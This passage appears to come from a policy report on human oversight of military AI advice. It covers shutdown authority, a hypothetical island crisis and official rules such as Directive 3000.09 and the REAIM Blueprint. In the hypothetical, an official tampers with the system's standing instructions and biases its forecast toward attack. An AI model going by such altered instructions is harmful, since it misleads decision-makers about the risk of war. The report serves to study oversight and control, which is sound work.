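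*Authority to shut the system down.* A named person can suspend the system, and staff know how to work without it. In the preprint of their article, Müller and colleagues list such emergency strategies as the last of their ten pillars and call them vital because a fault can spread through every process that uses the system. The main drawback of a shutdown is losing a system that may be working properly.

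The trading firm Knight Capital is a good example of why staff need to rehearse a shutdown. On 1 August 2012, its faulty software sent millions of unintended orders to US stock markets. Staff tried to fix the problem by removing new code from the servers where it was working correctly, which made the problem worse. The firm lost more than $460 million from about 45 minutes of trading. US regulators found that it had no adequate written procedures for such an incident. In a ministry, switching off a model does not remove its forecasts from briefings that people have already read, so the shutdown plan also needs a way to withdraw those forecasts.

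### An imagined crisis over an island

Suppose a government runs a system like the one Assaad and Williams imagine, which analyses threats and suggests how to use force. At 06:00 on a Monday it reports an 80% chance that a rival will land troops on a disputed island within three days, because amphibious ships are loading in the rival's main port. It recommends sinking them there. The duty officer applies the seven procedures in order:

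1. **Human judgement, 06:30.** Two analysts who know about the ships but have not seen the system's output put the chance of a landing at 10% and 25%. The gap does not show who is right, but it tells staff to look for a reason.

2. **Verification, 07:00 to 15:00.** A separate team asks an allied navy for its observations and studies shipping data that the system does not use. The ships are taking on vehicles and fuel, but nobody has seen ammunition. That makes a landing less likely, although ammunition could come last.

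3. **Challenge, 15:00.** The challenge team presents two opposing arguments. The rival may be reacting to the government's own naval patrol the week before. Or it may be hiding the ammunition, and the analysts may be too relaxed because a similar loading last year turned out to be an exercise. The team suggests calling the rival's defence ministry to ask what the ships are for and whether observers may watch.

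4. **Logs, 16:00.** The integrator finds that the system's estimate was 35% on Sunday. The ships' movements do not explain the jump, but overnight an official had added "assume hostile intent" to the system's standing instructions. Without those words, the estimate falls to 40%.

5. **Permitted uses, 17:00.** The government's rules allow AI warnings to support precautions but not a first strike. Staff therefore take the recommendation to sink the ships out of the briefing. The prime minister sends more patrol aircraft and tells the rival about them to avoid alarming it. The navy may still propose a strike, but only on other evidence.

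6. **Review time, until 17:00 on Tuesday.** An order to fire first must wait 24 hours after the full briefing, unless an attack begins. An admiral objects that the ships may have sailed by then and will be harder to hit. The admiral is right, and the government accepted this cost when it made the rule.

7. **Shutdown, 17:30 on Monday.** The integrator suspends the part of the system that suggests uses of force, because the same instruction affected it, and notifies everyone who received its advice. The prime minister may reverse this in writing. The analysts continue by hand.

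By Monday evening the analysts agree that the chance of invasion is about 20%. The procedures have removed a bad reason for attacking, but the risk is still serious, and the prime minister has to decide whether to reinforce the island, negotiate or wait.

The example also favours the procedures, because the log contained an obvious fault. If the integrator had found nothing wrong, the government would have spent most of a day checking, and the estimates would still have been 80% from the machine and 10% and 25% from the analysts. The steps also don't have to follow such a strict order. In a real crisis, an integrator should probably read the log while others verify the facts. In the example, that would have exposed the added instruction by breakfast.

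### What official rules require

The best-known US rule is Defense Department Directive 3000.09, on autonomy in weapon systems. The Cove, the Australian Army's professional-development site, explains that the 2023 version requires weapon systems to be designed so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". That version was still in use in February 2026, when OpenAI cited it in describing its new contract with the Pentagon.

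The directive covers weapons that select or engage targets with some autonomy. If software recommends a target and an officer then orders an ordinary air strike, the directive does not govern the recommendation. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini criticise the wider debate for the same focus on autonomous weapons. They argue that decision-support systems raise equally urgent problems, because time pressure, opacity and human limits can sideline people even when they formally make the decision. They want to extend "meaningful human control", a standard from the debate on autonomous weapons, to these systems. Harvard's Belfer Center describes a "regulatory vacuum" because legal guardrails for both autonomous weapons and decision-support systems are still being developed.

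The gap is narrower for choosing targets than for starting a war. The laws of war bind a commander whatever software the staff used, so a strike on a school can be illegal without any rule on AI. In January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the Pentagon to put "any lawful use" wording into its AI contracts. That wording limits the restrictions suppliers can impose, so existing law and the Pentagon's own policies matter more.

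The British directive is broader, because it also requires appropriate human oversight of decision support. But it binds the defence ministry, whereas a decision to go to war involves the prime minister, the Cabinet and intelligence agencies outside that ministry. An AI summary produced by the prime minister's own staff could fall outside the directive.

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions requires states to check whether a new "weapon, means or method of warfare" would break international law. Müller and colleagues say that systems advising on the resort to force should arguably face the same check. It is doubtful that advice to a head of government counts as a method of warfare, and they concede that nobody could answer the legal question conclusively for a system whose behaviour is unpredictable. The United States is also not a party to the protocol.

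International commitments are broader still, but most are political promises. The United States launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states support it. It covers decision support as well as weapons. States that endorse it agree to train users to understand a system's limits and to reduce automation bias. They also agree to be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. Personnel must also "exercise appropriate care", which *Moving toward Best Practices in Accountability and Military Use of AI* interprets as a duty to make conscious decisions that fit the system, the target and the surroundings. This guidance is useful for an air strike but does not cover how a president should treat a forecast of war.

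About 60 states, not including China, endorsed the REAIM Blueprint for Action, which came out of a 2024 summit in Seoul on responsible military AI. The Blueprint says that people remain responsible for the use and effects of military AI, and it calls for human control and involvement in all actions critical to "informing and executing" decisions on nuclear weapons. The word "informing" extends the commitment to advice and warning. A draft of the Political Declaration contained the same commitment, but the final version of November 2023 left it out.

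Support for the REAIM process has since weakened. At the next summit, in A Coruña, Spain, in February 2026, 35 of the 85 countries present endorsed a new set of principles, but the United States and China did not.

In December 2024 the United Nations General Assembly adopted resolution 79/239, its first on military AI in general, and asked states and others for their views. Erskine's policy report was one of the replies. A year later the Assembly called for informal talks in Geneva in 2026. UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, described a shared sense of urgency and unresolved issues at its 2025 conference on military AI. The UN's older Geneva talks, under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, deal with autonomous weapons.

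Commitments on nuclear weapons come closest to covering the resort to force, since a nuclear first strike could start a war. In 2022 the United States, Britain and France each promised to keep humans in control of nuclear decisions. The US promise covered actions critical to informing and executing a president's decision. In November 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. A US law passed the following month made it national policy that AI should not compromise the principle that people must act to carry out such a decision. Neither the agreement nor the law deals with an AI forecast that persuades a president to give the order. In late 2025 the UN General Assembly adopted a resolution on the risks of AI in nuclear command and control, but the United States and Russia voted against it.

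| Rule or commitment | Covers AI advice? | Addresses the resort to force? | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| US Directive 3000.09, 2023 | No, only weapon systems | No | Binds the Defense Department |
| British directive, 2024 | Yes | Not specifically | Binds the defence ministry |
| Political Declaration, 2023 | Yes | Not specifically | Political promise |
| REAIM Blueprint, 2024 | Yes | Only for nuclear weapons | Political promise |
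| UN resolution 79/239, 2024 | Yes, in general terms | Not specifically | Not binding |
| Biden–Xi agreement, 2024 | No | Only for nuclear weapons | Political promise |

None of these texts sets out how a government should handle AI advice on whether to start a conventional war. The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) doubts that broad principles are enough even for targeting. It cites research that found everyday choices about design, training and use can reduce people's role in decisions on the use of force. An office's procedures may therefore matter more than the principles its government has endorsed.

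### Checks that weaken deterrence

Osonde Osoba's scenario, in which inefficient governance lengthens a state's decisions and so undermines deterrence, is an objection to several of these procedures, above all to the minimum review time. A threat to respond deters an attacker only if the response can arrive in time to matter. For a quick seizure of territory, the defender needs:

decision time + time to deploy < time the attacker needs to secure the territory

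Suppose the rival could secure the island in 30 hours and the government's forces need 20 hours to arrive. The government then has less than ten hours to decide. If a rule required 24 hours of review, its forces would arrive 14 hours too late. The rule is meant to help the government judge an attack, but it could encourage one, because a rival that knew about the rule could plan around it.

This is a strong objection to a uniform delay, but a weaker one to the rule in the imagined crisis, because that rule stops applying once an attack begins. A government can also agree on defensive responses in advance and send forces towards the island while the review continues. The admiral's complaint is harder to answer, because waiting does give up the chance to destroy the ships in port. But the ability to strike first at short notice is also dangerous, because a rival that expects a hasty attack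 has a reason to attack even sooner.

How much a state loses by waiting depends on whether its forces can survive a first strike. A country with nuclear missiles on hidden submarines can retaliate days later, whereas one whose aircraft are all at two airfields may feel it has to act within minutes. In Benjamin Zala's view, AI software that detects unusual patterns could make a state more confident that its retaliatory forces would survive. That state could then allow more time for review.

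Horowitz (2026) questions the assumption that AI must make nuclear crises more dangerous, because decision-makers who know the technology's faults might be more careful about where they rely on algorithms in early warning and strikes. This is plausible for a government that has seen its system fail, but less so for one whose system has seemed reliable for years. Osoba wants governments to balance accountability against speed and does not conclude that they should drop the rules. Nobody has tested his scenario in a real crisis or measured how much delay is possible without undermining deterrence.

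### When people cannot keep pace

Another objection is that people cannot keep up with the machines they are supposed to control. Witnesses told Congress on 16 September 2026 that human approval may not be enough to ensure control over AI-enabled decisions (Oliverio, 2026, *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*).

In targeting, a commander can slow the campaign to the speed of the reviewers. Suppose, as in the earlier calculation, that 20 people are on duty at every hour, which gives 28,800 minutes of work a day. If a rule requires two of them to spend an hour each on every target, the team can approve at most 240 targets a day (28,800 ÷ 120). US forces struck an average of about 340 a day in Iran, so under this rule the commander would have had to add eight or nine reviewers to every shift or attack fewer targets. A slower campaign could give the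 enemy time to move its weapons, but because the commander would have chosen the pace, nobody could claim that people were unable to keep up.

Decisions to start a war usually leave more time. Sixteen days passed between Netanyahu's presentation in the Situation Room and Trump's order to attack Iran, and a 24-hour review would have fitted easily. The objection is much stronger for missile warnings. A missile can travel between continents in about 30 minutes, and after detection and checking, a president may have ten minutes or less to decide. A challenge team cannot do much in that time, so a government has to do nearly all the checking beforehand and rely on sensors that fail in different ways.

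### Keeping AI out of some decisions

A government can decide not to use AI for advice that people cannot check properly. Jenny Davis, who wants experts in the loop, also proposes a ban on automating decisions about whether to use force. Such a ban would be clear and fairly easy to accept, because few governments want to give up these decisions. AI Frontiers' *AI Will Not Start a Nuclear War, but Humans Might* argues that no government is likely to delegate a nuclear launch to a machine. It predicts that AI will raise the risk of nuclear war in other ways, through arms races, miscalculation and the speed of machines. A ban on automation would not address most of these risks, because a leader could still follow bad advice.

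Renic goes further and opposes relying on AI for some of the judgements behind a decision. He considers two that seem well suited to software because they involve probabilities: whether a war has a reasonable prospect of success, and whether a limited use of force would escalate. In his view, false confidence in such calculations makes people less sensitive to the tragedy of violence and so more likely to use force unwisely. A ministry could follow his advice by letting software count ships but not estimate the chance of victory. This limit would be hard to enforce, since an estimate of enemy losses provides much of what is needed to forecast victory. It would also rule out AI forecasts that correct a leader's overconfidence.

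Zala's proposal is more moderate. He accepts AI in early warning but would limit how its warnings are used, giving priority to evasive manoeuvres and verifying arms-control agreements. Mistakes in these uses are usually easier to correct than a mistaken launch. A submarine that changes course because of a false alarm loses some time and perhaps reveals its position, and inspectors can check the photographs if software wrongly identifies a new missile silo.

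Zala's argument depends on changes in weapons as well as software. Precise conventional missiles, missile defences and anti-satellite weapons can threaten a rival's nuclear forces without a nuclear explosion. A state might therefore treat a conventional attack, or a false warning of one, as the start of a nuclear war. Zala concludes that governments should assess the risks of AI in these weapons and in early warning, not only in launch orders. He includes allies without nuclear weapons, such as Australia, which hosts a joint facility at Pine Gap that supports US missile warning. An error there could affect a nuclear decision in Washington.

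This approach is weak because a leader cannot forget a warning. If the screen shows an incoming attack, the warning will influence the leader's next decision even if the rules allow it to guide only evasive manoeuvres. Staff could reduce this effect by sending the warning first to the crews who need to move, and to the leader only with the results of an independent check. But in a ten-minute crisis, holding back a true warning could be disastrous, and few leaders would accept the arrangement.

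Zala also recommends expanding unilateral moratoriums and holding regular talks between rivals to agree on red lines and exchange information. Such promises are hard to verify because a rival cannot see which software a leader consulted. However, a state that restricts its own use of AI warnings still gains some protection, because it is less likely to attack in response to a false alarm from its own systems.
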